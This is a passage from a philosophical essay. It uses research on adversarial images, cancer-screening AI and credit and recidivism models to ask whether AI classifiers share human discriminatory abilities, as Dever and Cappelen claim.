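Zhou and Firestone collected pictures of this visible kind. Many were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently assigns to a familiar category. The network AlexNet, for instance, classified a golden blob as a bagel. For each of 48 such patterns, people guessed which of two labels the network had chosen. When the other label was random, they were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They also did better than chance when the other label was the network's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel".

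These patterns seem less bizarre given that the classifier must distribute its probabilities over a fixed list of labels. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it looks to be a dog, but the classifier's labels can't express that difference. Perhaps "bagel" is just the best label on the list for a golden blob, and people forced to choose from the same list would agree.

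Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much less agreement between people and the machine. In one version, people chose among all 48 labels for each of the 48 patterns, and Zhou and Firestone reported that 88 per cent of them agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. That figure counts everyone who matched the machine at least twice, plus half of those who matched it once. Someone guessing at random would match it once on average. About 26 per cent of random guessers would match it at least twice and another 37 per cent exactly once, so the same method would give a figure of 45 per cent even if everyone were guessing. The average person matched the machine on 10 per cent of the patterns, compared with 2 per cent by chance, and none of the 335 people in this version matched it on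 half of the patterns.

Dujmović and colleagues' own experiments suggest that people were making educated guesses from colour and simple shapes. AlexNet had classified a glowing orange curve as a volcano, for example, and "volcano" is easy to pick when the other three options are random labels. With random alternatives, people chose the network's label for half of ten such patterns. When the alternatives fitted the picture equally well, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The network's confidence in its own label had been above 99 per cent, with a thousand categories to choose from.

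They also compared different patterns that the network assigned to the same category with equal confidence. People matched the network well above chance on the patterns that looked most like the category, but fell below chance on those that looked least like it. The network's confidence therefore did not predict which patterns people would find convincing. Because the same procedure produced both sorts of pattern, limited eyesight probably does not explain the difference. Other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people notice at once and ignore.

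Zhou and Firestone conjectured that visible alterations that fool many accurate systems will tend to look to people like the category they imitate. For example, a sticker that makes networks classify a banana as a toaster looks rather like a toaster. But when Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 patterns on which at least nine of ten networks agreed, people choosing between competing labels picked the networks' answer less often than they would have by chance. People can thus sometimes guess how networks will classify these images, but far less often than we would expect if people and networks recognised objects in the same way.

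### Small effects on human choices

If people share any of a network's sensitivity to these alterations, we should be able to push their judgements in the same direction. Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs so that ten networks would mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake or broccoli for cabbage, and the reverse. They first passed the pictures through a filter that imitated the blurring of the human eye. Then 38 people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, too briefly to be sure of the answer, and chose between the two categories.

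People made more errors on the altered pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues, an overlapping team, put the increase in this setup at 4 to 9 percentage points over a control in which the same pattern was turned upside down. The control matters because any pattern spoils a picture a little, but inverting the pattern removes most of its effect on networks. Even so, the upright pattern might simply have covered more of what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

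Later experiments avoided this problem and put no limit on viewing time. People saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph, such as one of an omelette, and had to choose which looked more like a cat. One version had been faintly altered to push networks towards "cat", and the other to push them towards a different category. People tended to choose the version altered towards "cat". When asked about the other category instead, they tended to choose the other version, which shows that they weren't just picking the more damaged picture.

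The alterations influenced people's choices only slightly. When no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, people made the choice the alterations were designed to produce on 52 per cent of trials. A network that had not been used to design the alterations did so on 85.3 per cent. The choice was also between two versions of an omelette, which nobody mistook for a cat. People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single altered pictures.

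So the alterations contain something that both people and networks respond to, which favours the comparison with illusions. But this faint signal outweighs the plain content of the picture for a network and not for a person. Two observers may be sensitive to the same thing but weigh it so differently that they have different abilities.

The shared part doesn't seem to come from a shared mechanism either. Alterations designed with convolutional networks swayed people, and so did alterations designed with vision transformers, which are less like the brain's visual system. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that both people and networks have picked up subtle statistical regularities in natural images. This gives Dever and Cappelen some common ground between people and AI systems, but they had a different kind in mind when they pointed out that people have neural nets too.

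### Features that people do not use

A network might also give strange answers because it responds to something real in the image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the category well but that people cannot make out. They call these features "non-robust" because a small alteration can remove or reverse them. Robust features, such as clear edges and meaningful combinations of colours, survive small alterations and make sense to people.

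In one experiment, the researchers altered photographs until a network misclassified them, then labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A dog that the network classified as a cat, for example, was labelled "cat". To a person, the labels would simply look wrong. Yet a new network trained on these pictures classified ordinary, unaltered photographs well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats and other labelled objects. When the researchers instead removed such patterns, called non-robust features, from the training pictures, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered photographs.

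This weakens the part of the 2021 argument in which Cappelen and Dever call the match between S and stop signs in the training photographs a "coincidental convergence". If S consists partly of patterns like these, the match is not a coincidence, because it also holds in new, unaltered photographs. But the result strengthens their suspicion that S is not what a driver would call the look of a stop sign.

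Researchers still disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they are real features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile patterns that are entangled with robust, meaningful ones from fragile patterns that are accidents of the dataset. It argues that fragile patterns may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds a category called "adversarial bugs", which are altered pictures that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights rather than a predictive pattern.

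The implications of a detector's failure depend on its cause. If stickers work by adding a pattern typical of some other sign, the detector has been tracking something in the world, and other networks trained on similar photographs will probably fail too. If the stickers exploit a blind spot, a second network with different weights may well classify the sign correctly, and the failure reveals little about what the first network generally responds to. Comparing several networks is a practical but inconclusive way to distinguish these cases.

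The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks the debate needs a theory of artefacts. An artefact in this sense is a pattern that comes partly from how someone collected or processed the data, like a lens flare in a photograph. It can be a reliable clue without being part of the thing photographed. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he asks whether people would use the hidden features in their own categories if they could recognise them. The title alludes to a puzzle by Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past evidence alone can't explain why people expect the next one to be green.

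Buckner's question has a fairly clear answer for stop signs, because people decide what a stop sign is. They made it red, eight-sided and legible so that drivers would notice it. A hidden pattern in the pixels could help a machine find the signs, but it could not show that people had been wrong about which objects were stop signs. For a category that people did not invent, such as a disease, a pattern they had overlooked might be a better guide to what belongs in it.

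### Pictures that a network cannot tell apart

Anyone who can recognise stop signs ignores certain differences, such as the angle or the weather. Researchers can learn which differences a network ignores by looking for very different pictures that it treats as the same. *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2018) used 40 photographs that AlexNet classified with near certainty. For each photograph, the researchers produced a noise-like image that AlexNet put in the same category, also with near certainty, and a lightly altered copy that AlexNet put in a wrong category. People saw the noise-like image as noise and the altered copy as the original object.

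Brain scans of three people, one of them an author, largely matched what people saw. In the early visual areas, the altered copies produced activity more like that produced by the originals than the noise did. In AlexNet, the activity in the intermediate layers did not match the network's answers, and the noise and the photographs became similar only at the output. This is weak evidence, since it comes from three people and a network from 2012, but it suggests that a network can give two pictures the same label without finding much in common between them.

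In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues created "model metamers", images that produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural photograph does. If a network discarded only the information that people discard, its metamers should look to people like the original object. But people could not recognise the metamers made from the later layers of most networks, and other networks often failed to recognise them too. This is hard to explain as an illusion, because the network responds to the metamer as it does to a normal photograph. Its ordinary way of recognising the object must therefore already leave out information that people need.

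In 2020 Tal Golan and colleagues tested which neural networks classify images most like people do. Accurate networks rarely disagree about ordinary test pictures, so the researchers made "controversial stimuli", pictures that two networks classify differently, much as the two simple detectors disagree about the balloon and the snowy sign. The networks that came closest to people's answers had learned something about what images of each category are like, as well as how to tell the categories apart. None of the networks fully predicted people's answers.

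The experiments suggest that networks have some of our ability to tell things apart. They can sort ordinary photographs correctly, and some of the alterations that change their answers also slightly influence people's. But the networks in these studies also relied on patterns that people cannot see or choose to ignore, even when nobody was trying to fool them, so their failures are not just those of human vision under unusual conditions.

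### Can the 2021 doubt and the later claim both stand?

In 2021 Cappelen and Dever described S as "almost certainly a property that no human mind could ever really grasp". In the later paper, Dever and Cappelen mention systems that sort scenes by whether they contain stop signs and write, "These discriminatory capacities are familiar to us." It is hard to see how a capacity to pick out a property nobody could grasp would be familiar.

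Context resolves part of the conflict. The 2021 passage is aimed at people who want to rely on the detector without asking what its output means, and Cappelen and Dever are not among them. They can say that such people can speak only of S, while a theory of content lets everyone else speak of stop signs. But the facts they use against their opponents, that the two networks diverge and that the stickers change the detector's output, remain true when someone adopts a theory of content.

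Their own theory is a form of externalism, the view that content depends partly on history, environment and society, not only on what is inside the system. They give the example of two people whose brains have the same internal organisation, but who have beliefs about different things because one lives surrounded by water and the other by a different clear liquid. Similarly, a detector's output could be about stop signs because of how people trained it, even if the mechanism inside responds to S. If so, the detector does make a mistake when stickers stop the light from blinking.

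This reconciles the doubt about S with the claim that the output means "stop sign", but it doesn't support the claim about abilities. The two people in the example have beliefs about different liquids, but neither could tell the liquids apart if someone switched the glasses. Externalism explains how a thought can be about water even when the thinker can't tell water from another liquid. A detector's training history may likewise settle what its light is about without making it any better at telling stop signs from other things. Dever and Cappelen need to establish the ability first, because the shared abilities are supposed to give people hope of finding a role for the contents. If the only reason to say that the detector discriminates stop signs is that its output is about stop signs, their argument is circular.

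A better defence is that abilities, too, depend on surroundings. The person who lives among water can tell it from everything else they are likely to drink, so it seems fair to say that they can recognise water, even though they would mistake a convincing substitute for it. In the same sense, a detector can recognise stop signs on roads where S and stop signs go together. Both works can then be right, because the detector has the ability on ordinary roads but may lose it when someone puts stickers on a sign, or when a city puts up signs unlike those in the training photographs.

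This defence, though, guarantees only that the task is familiar. People who misread a sign can usually say afterwards what misled them, and other drivers can predict that snow or a low sun will cause trouble. But someone can know exactly what the light is supposed to mean and still have little idea which signs a detector that relies on S will miss.

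## Do tumour classifiers use the signs that doctors use?

Unlike stop signs, tumours aren't designed to be easy to recognise. The visible signs of cancer can be faint, and doctors need years of practice to learn them. In doubtful cases, they examine a tissue sample or wait to see whether the disease develops. A program trained on the results might learn to use the same signs as doctors, or others that predict cancer equally well.

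### What pigeons can learn

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues trained pigeons to sort slides of human breast tissue into benign (harmless) and malignant (cancerous). Each slide appeared on a touchscreen. After a bird had pecked at it several times, a blue and a yellow button appeared beside it, one for benign and the other for malignant. Pecking the right button released a food pellet, while pecking the wrong one brought the same slide back. Four birds started with 24 slides each, and their accuracy rose from 50 per cent (chance) to 85 per cent in 15 days.

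The birds might have memorised the slides, so the researchers mixed in 24 new ones. Any answer to a new slide earned food, which kept the birds from learning the correct answers during the test. The birds were right on 87 per cent of the familiar slides and 85 per cent of the new ones, so they had found something in the tissue that correlates with cancer.

Four other birds learned from slides in a single shade of purple, matched for brightness. They did as well as the first group on the training slides but scored only about 70 per cent on new ones. Colour and brightness evidently helped the first group but were not essential. Pathologists use colour too, and some hold a slide against a white sleeve to judge how blue it is. The birds' mistakes also made some sense, as they had trouble with a benign slide full of densely packed cells and a malignant one that had unusually few cells and some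 structures resembling normal ducts.

Mammograms (breast X-rays) were harder. Another group of birds learned to spot microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer, and scored 84 per cent on familiar images and 72 per cent on new ones. Levenson and colleagues compare this task to finding seeds on cluttered ground. The birds failed only at telling malignant masses from benign ones, a task radiologists got right about 80 per cent of the time. After 80 days of training, two birds had reached about 80 per cent on the training images and two about 60 per cent, but all four did no better than chance on new images. They had memorised the pictures without learning any sign of cancer, such as the spiky edge of some malignant masses.

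The pigeons learned much as a stop-sign detector does, from labelled examples. Classifiers have categories taken from human life, which was one reason to think AI systems are closer to people than dogs are. But a pigeon can acquire such a category in two weeks, though it presumably has no idea what cancer is, so we can infer more from the category about the trainer than about the learner. A similar mechanism doesn't guarantee a similar ability either, since a pigeon's early vision works much like a person's and the pigeons still failed on the masses.

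### How well do current systems find cancer?

Current AI systems can do the task that the pigeons failed at. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial program with 1,258 specialists from the British screening service on 600 difficult cases. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that an observer will rate a randomly chosen breast with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. The program's AUC was 0.942 and the specialists' average was 0.878. The specialists were at some disadvantage, because they knew that the test contained many cancers and could not consult the patients' earlier mammograms, which they would do in a clinic.

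The largest randomised trial, MASAI, took place in ordinary screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancer. Screening found 80.5 per cent of the cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and in both groups 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer got the all-clear. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that screening with AI was not appreciably worse.

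Radiologists still made the decisions in MASAI, so the trial tested radiologists and AI working together. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) cites another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about 98 per cent as many cancers as two radiologists did. These results leave little doubt that programs can tell cancer from healthy tissue about as well as specialists can.

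### Do they miss the same cancers?

Some studies report results for each cancer, which lets readers calculate error consistency. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (2026) covers 454 women in South Korea who developed cancer in their other breast.

| | AI found it | AI missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists found it | 205 | 38 | 243 |
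| Radiologists missed it | 66 | 145 | 211 |
| Total | 271 | 183 | 454 |

The AI and the radiologists had the same result for 77 per cent of the cancers, compared with the 51 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated. Kappa is therefore about 0.54, which is higher than it was between people viewing the distorted photographs in Wolff and colleagues' experiment.

This probably overstates the similarity. Ultrasound, other scans or physical examinations revealed the cancers that radiologists missed, and some may not have been visible on a mammogram. Any observer would miss those, whatever cues it used. If 100 of the 145 shared misses were invisible, kappa for the remaining cancers would be only 0.27. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is plausible. For 82 of the 119 Swiss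 interval cancers it describes, radiologists could find no sign on the earlier mammogram even in hindsight.

Other evidence also suggests that programs and doctors find many of the same cases hard. The program that Taib and colleagues tested failed to locate 13 of 328 tumours. The typical specialist missed about 17 per cent of all tumours, but the specialists' median error rate for these 13 was 63 per cent. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) reports that a program in Norway gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers radiologists had found at screening but only 44.5 per cent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

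In skin cancer too, images that are difficult for networks tend to be difficult for doctors. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained networks of five designs to make diagnoses from close-up photographs of skin. There were more images that every network misdiagnosed than chance would predict. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, then assessed 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their agreement with the correct diagnosis, measured by kappa, was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. They also agreed less with one another about the difficult images.

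Networks and doctors may make the same mistakes for reasons other than shared cues. The dermatologists found 18 of the 270 photographs blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose. If some recorded diagnoses were wrong, networks and doctors who correctly disagreed with them would also appear to share a mistake.

Two small studies found less overlap. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (2026) used 30 cases. The AI did badly on seven and most radiologists got six wrong, but only one case was in both groups, and chance would have put one or two there. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025), van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues selected 26 cancers on which a program and at least one radiologist had disagreed, and showed them to 14 other radiologists. The cancers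 that people had missed were larger than those the program had missed, with a median size of 21 millimetres compared with 9, and more often contained suspicious calcifications. Van Winkel and colleagues think that the radiologists had often overlooked the cancer, whereas the program had assessed it and rated it as not quite suspicious enough. This explanation is tentative because the 14 radiologists disagreed so much about the images.

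Programs and radiologists thus share some of their errors, but it's unclear how much of the overlap comes from images that nobody could read.

### What happens when the mammogram is blurred?

We can find out more directly which cues an observer uses by removing information from the image and seeing whether the verdict changes. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues did this by blurring mammograms in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022). Ten radiologists read the same 720 examinations, each at one of nine levels from sharp to heavily blurred. Five networks of the same design read every examination at every level.

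For microcalcifications, blurring made both the radiologists and the networks perform worse. The specks are so small that any observer needs fine detail to see them, so this result doesn't show whether people and networks use the same cues. For masses and other soft-tissue lesions, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists, but the networks became less confident and worse at separating cancers from everything else. The networks had been relying on fine detail that the radiologists did not need. This difference disappeared when the researchers pooled the two kinds of lesion.

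The networks might have done worse on blurred mammograms only because they hadn't been trained on any. Makino and colleagues therefore trained new networks on blurred images. On soft-tissue lesions, these separated cancers from other cases about as well as the networks trained on sharp images. So the original networks used fine detail but could have learned to do the task without it. In Wolff and colleagues' experiment, too, blurring had made a network's errors more like people's. The same network design can learn a more or less human way of doing the task, depending on the images it receives.

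The fine detail that the networks used was mostly outside the areas where a radiologist would look. Seven radiologists marked as many as three suspicious areas in each image from 120 of the examinations. When the researchers blurred only the tissue outside these areas, the original networks did about as badly on soft-tissue lesions as when the whole image was blurred. The study included only about 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions, though a second network design gave the same results.

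People may still be able to perceive what the networks were using. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, discuss evidence that radiologists can tell normal from abnormal mammograms at better than chance within half a second. They can do this even when the image shows the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other, or was taken years before a cancer became visible. This ability seems to depend on fine detail, because blurring the image greatly weakens it.

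Raat and colleagues then trained 15 people with no medical background, telling them only which category each image belonged to. Nine of them improved steadily and became better at recognising abnormal mammograms without a visible lesion, but they kept little of this improvement a week later. A breast-cancer network of the time did poorly on the same images. The network's result is now out of date, since several programs flag some cancers years before doctors find them.

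People may therefore be sensitive to the kind of texture that Makino and colleagues' networks relied on, while radiologists ignore it when they have time to examine a lesion. Nobody has shown that the texture is the same in both cases. If it is, the texture is like the signal in the faintly altered photographs, which slightly influenced people but completely changed a network's answer.

### Ink marks and hospital markers

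Networks can also use shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are not what the label is meant to mark. Some shortcuts have nothing to do with the body. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around a mole they plan to remove. Because they remove moles that look dangerous, ink will tend to appear beside melanomas in a collection of photographs, and a network trained on that collection can come to treat ink as a sign of cancer. The network may then call a harmless mole malignant when a doctor has drawn around it. Makino and colleagues report that such markings raised the false-alarm rate of a skin-cancer classifier, which had European approval as a medical device, by about 40 percentage points.

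In 2018, John Zech and others documented a different shortcut in networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. Pneumonia was much more common in the images from some hospitals than others, and the networks could identify which hospital an image came from, partly by the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, and pneumonia appears in 300 from one hospital but only 10 from the other. A network that ignored the lungs and responded only to the hospital's marker would have an AUC of about 0.78 on the combined images. On images from either hospital alone, its AUC would be 0.5, which is chance. Its designers would discover this only if they tested each hospital separately or tried the network somewhere new.

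These cases are several years old. Newer mammography programs mark the places they rate as suspicious, which makes it possible to check for such shortcuts. When Taib and colleagues required the program to locate the tumour as well as pick out the right breast, its AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.929, a smaller drop than the specialists', from 0.878 to 0.851. A program might use ink or a hospital marker to predict that a patient is likely to have cancer, but it couldn't use either to locate the tumour within the breast. So for cancers that doctors can see, a good program usually responds to the tumour.

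The evidence is weaker for cancers that radiologists miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that, in British screening data, a program flagged 25 per cent of the women who later had an interval cancer. It marked the correct breast in 88 per cent of these cases but the exact site in only 58 per cent. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) found a similar proportion among 46 interval cancers on three-dimensional mammograms, where a program marked the right place for 16 and the wrong place for 11.

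When the program marks the wrong place in the correct breast, it may sometimes be responding to a change in the surrounding tissue, as people seem to do at a glance. The mark may also be a lucky false alarm, but chance would pick the correct breast only half the time.

### Seeing what experts cannot

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) bears on what happens when a program flags something that doctors can't see. It used the mammograms of about 46,000 British women to compare two human readers with a pair made up of one human reader and a Google program. When the two readers disagreed, two further people made the final decision. At one of the two screening centres, they also reviewed every case that both readers had flagged.

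Before this review, the human and the program together flagged 32.4 per cent of later interval cancers, compared with 15.4 per cent for the two humans. Some of those flags were probably lucky, because the human and the program also flagged 11.8 per cent of women without cancer, compared with 8.7 per cent for the two humans. After the review, most of the advantage was gone, with 8.8 per cent of interval cancers still flagged for the human and the program and 5.9 per cent for the two humans.

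The reviewers had overruled the program in 93 cases where the woman did have cancer or would later develop it. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of these. In 36, the program had marked the wrong place, so the reviewers had reason to be unconvinced. In the other 48, it had correctly marked at least one cancer, but they still overruled it. The reviewers knew what the output meant but could not see in the image what had produced it, a practical example of the difficulty that shared abilities are supposed to reduce.

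Some of these cancers may be impossible for any human reader to detect. Taib and colleagues describe a Norwegian review in which a program correctly located 93 cancers that radiologists had missed at screening. For 24 of them, a panel of four specialists found no sign of cancer even when they went back to the mammograms.

Networks can also recognise familiar categories in images where doctors did not know they were visible. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors could not do this. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks could predict the race recorded for a patient from chest X-rays and other scans, which radiologists cannot do either. The networks could do this even when the images were so degraded that a person would hardly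 recognise them as X-rays.

Dever and Cappelen infer that the core abilities of AI systems are familiar partly because people built the systems to distinguish things that people care about. These cases show a gap in that inference, because nobody is familiar with seeing the difference between male and female in a retina, even though the difference itself is familiar to everyone. The result on race raises the further worry that a network built for diagnosis could use a distinction that its designers neither wanted nor knew was there.

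Dever and Cappelen could reply that the relevant ability is telling the sick from the healthy, which doctors can also do, though they sometimes need a tissue sample. People might also learn to see some of the new signs. But the first reply, like the defence of the stop-sign detector, shows only that we share the task, not that we use the same signs. The reviewers in the British study knew the task well, but the marked tissue often looked normal to them.

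The medical evidence is strong that programs and doctors agree on ordinary cases, and there is some evidence that they make the same errors. Whether they use the same signs depends on the kind of cancer. When a tumour is visible, a program usually marks the spot a radiologist would mark, though it may also use texture elsewhere that the radiologist ignores. A radiologist can therefore treat a mark on a visible mass much like a colleague's opinion, but a mark on apparently healthy tissue could be an early cancer or a false alarm, and human experience is little help in telling which. None of these experiments tested whether programs and doctors treat the same tumours as similar.

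## Does the claim extend to credit risk, which nobody can see?

Credit scoring is a harder case than road signs or scans for the claim that AI abilities are familiar. A tumour is already in the body when a machine scans it, even if no doctor can make it out, but when somebody applies for a loan, the default the bank fears has not happened and may never happen. The 2021 book opens with credit scoring.

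### Lucie's score

Cappelen and Dever imagine a woman named Lucie who needs a mortgage. She enters her financial history on her bank's website and hands over her social media passwords. Within minutes, with no human directly involved in the decision, the bank turns her down because a program called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550, which counts as very poor.

Lucie asks what the 550 means, and the bank tells her it represents how creditworthy she is. She then asks what makes it mean that. The bank explains the network's layers and training, but she cannot see what this arithmetic has to do with a loan.

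Her third question is how the 550 was derived from other meaningful considerations. She asks what the number 13,483, which one unit in the middle of the network produced, has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself. She then asks whether the problem was her low income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fact that she follows fans of French film on Twitter. The bank can find each of these items among the roughly 100,000 numbers that went into the network, but it cannot tell her how much any of them affected her score.

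SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases, each labeled with the score a human credit assessor had given it. So the program learned to match assessors. Its training never compared its answers with what borrowers later repaid.

In a footnote to the later paper, Dever and Cappelen write that their claim "plausibly" extends to programs that assess credit or recidivism (reoffending). These programs need no sensory input, but they process "the same sort of information about people" that human assessors use.

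### Is it the same information?

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) uses unusually complete records from a Chinese lender to small businesses, including all 205 coded facts about borrowers and their accounts that the loan officers could see. Liu trained one model to predict whether borrowers would repay, and a separate model for each officer to predict that officer's decisions. The repayment model's predictions depended on 147 of the facts, while the officer models' predictions depended on only 25 to 56.

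The officers also seem to have combined facts more simply than the repayment model did. A formula that gave each fact a fixed weight accounted for 83 to 92 per cent of the variation in the officers' modelled decisions, but only 66 per cent in the repayment model's predictions. Such a formula misses cases where one fact changes the importance of another, as when education matters more in some industries than in others.

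But the officers had information the model lacked, because they telephoned borrowers and could ask, for example, why cash flow had suddenly jumped. To measure this "soft" information, Liu used the part of each decision that the coded facts could not explain. This measure strongly predicted how the loan turned out.

The difference is larger with newer systems. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes another Chinese lender whose AI system uses more than 20,000 variables, including credit-registry data and records of what applicants buy. The system makes its recommendation first. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour, which is too short for anyone to weigh 20,000 variables.

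The footnote is right that loan officers and credit models both work from facts about people's money and behaviour. But each lacks much of the information the other uses, whereas a driver and a stop-sign detector at least respond to the same sign.

### What is there to tell apart?

If a credit model has a discriminatory capacity, it might be the capacity to pick out applicants who will default. Nobody can perceive that an applicant will default, and whether they do may depend on an illness or a recession that doesn't appear anywhere in their records.

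The property might instead be that the applicant is a high risk now. But how risky Lucie is depends on whom we compare her with. Suppose that 5 per cent of borrowers with her income default, but 15 per cent of those with both her income and her late payments. A clerk who knows only her income will put her risk at 5 per cent, and a program given both facts will put it at 15 per cent, though neither has misread anything. If she repays a loan, that doesn't show that either figure was wrong.

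Forecasters still differ in how well they separate people who later default from people who don't, and researchers can measure this over many cases. The best-known comparison between people and a program is about crime rather than credit.

### Forecasting reoffending

Courts in the United States use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports a test in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with online workers who had no experience of criminal justice. The workers read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants, giving their sex, age and criminal history, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Their pooled answers were right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for COMPAS, although COMPAS used 137 pieces of information and the workers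 had seven. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS.

The workers and COMPAS made the same prediction for 69.2 per cent of the defendants. Because there were only two possible answers, this is also how often they were both right or both wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 55 per cent, so their error consistency is about 0.31. They could have made the same errors without reasoning alike, because any sensible forecaster will be wrong about a young man with many convictions who stays out of trouble.

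Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The workers were told after each answer whether it was right, the descriptions contained little except the most predictive facts, and nearly half of the defendants had reoffended. Lin and colleagues varied these conditions with 645 people and four sets of cases. On the original cases, with feedback, the result was almost the same as before. People were right 64 per cent of the time, COMPAS 65 per cent and a simple statistical model 68 per cent.

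People did much worse when the outcome was rarer. Only 11 per cent of the defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS and the statistical model predicted this with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 per cent for people who got feedback and 60 per cent for people who did not. The participants kept overestimating the risk even though the instructions repeatedly gave them the true rate.

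The 89 per cent accuracy does not by itself show an ability to tell defendants apart, because someone who predicted that nobody would commit a violent crime would score the same. A better test is whether a forecaster ranks people who reoffend as higher risk than those who do not.

Lin and colleagues ran this test on people on probation, 9 per cent of whom later went to prison. The descriptions added ten further facts, on matters such as work and drinking. The half that participants ranked as riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who went to prison, compared with 50 per cent expected in a random half. The figure was 74 per cent for a standard risk checklist and 80 per cent for the statistical model. When the descriptions gave only a few basic facts, participants ranked about as well as the tools did. The extra facts improved the model's ranking but made little or no difference to the participants'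 ranking.

The participants were laypeople, but Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which such tools also outperformed judges and correctional officers. Judges are further handicapped because they may never learn what happened to the people they sentenced. People and programs seem to have similar abilities when a couple of facts carry most of the information, and different ones when the evidence is richer.

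### Loan officers and machines

Professional lenders differ from models even more clearly. In Liu's data, the loans that officers made earned 15.6 per cent. Liu estimates that giving the larger loans to the borrowers the repayment model rated highest would have earned 21.5 per cent. When Liu divided the borrowers into ten equal groups from worst to best, the officers' and the model's placements differed by more than one group for 74 per cent of borrowers, and by more than five groups for 22 per cent. Officers overreacted to striking figures in the accounts, and the more experienced ones were no less prone to this.

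When Liu trained a separate version of the model on each officer's own past cases, the model still outperformed the officers, so its advantage did not come only from training on more loans.

A randomised experiment in car lending gives stronger evidence, because it measured the results of real decisions by both humans and a machine. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared these decisions on 140,000 applications. The machine's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had 6.8 per cent fewer defaults. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the machine did better on riskier and more complicated ones. Some of the difference reflects the lenders' incentives. The human underwriters had reason to offer cheap loans to win customers, so a bad loan doesn't always show that they failed to recognise a bad borrower.

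People have some skill at judging credit risk. *Screening Peers Softly* (Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues, 2016) found that non-expert peer-to-peer lenders predicted default 45 per cent more accurately than the borrowers' exact credit scores did, even though the lenders could not see those scores. They did so partly by using information that a standard score leaves out.

Human judgement can also improve on a modern AI system. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans from 2024 on which officers had the final say. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, while the estimate for following the AI system's recommendation was 12,109. Officers increased profit more when their notes recorded soft information, such as a family's willingness to help or the reason for a lawsuit, but they lowered it on about 43 per cent of the loans. Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta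 on businesses that sell on credit. Giving people more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation reduced risk, especially with private clients with no social media accounts.

These gains fit the view that people and credit models have different abilities, because an officer who could do only what the model already does would add nothing.

### What the label measures

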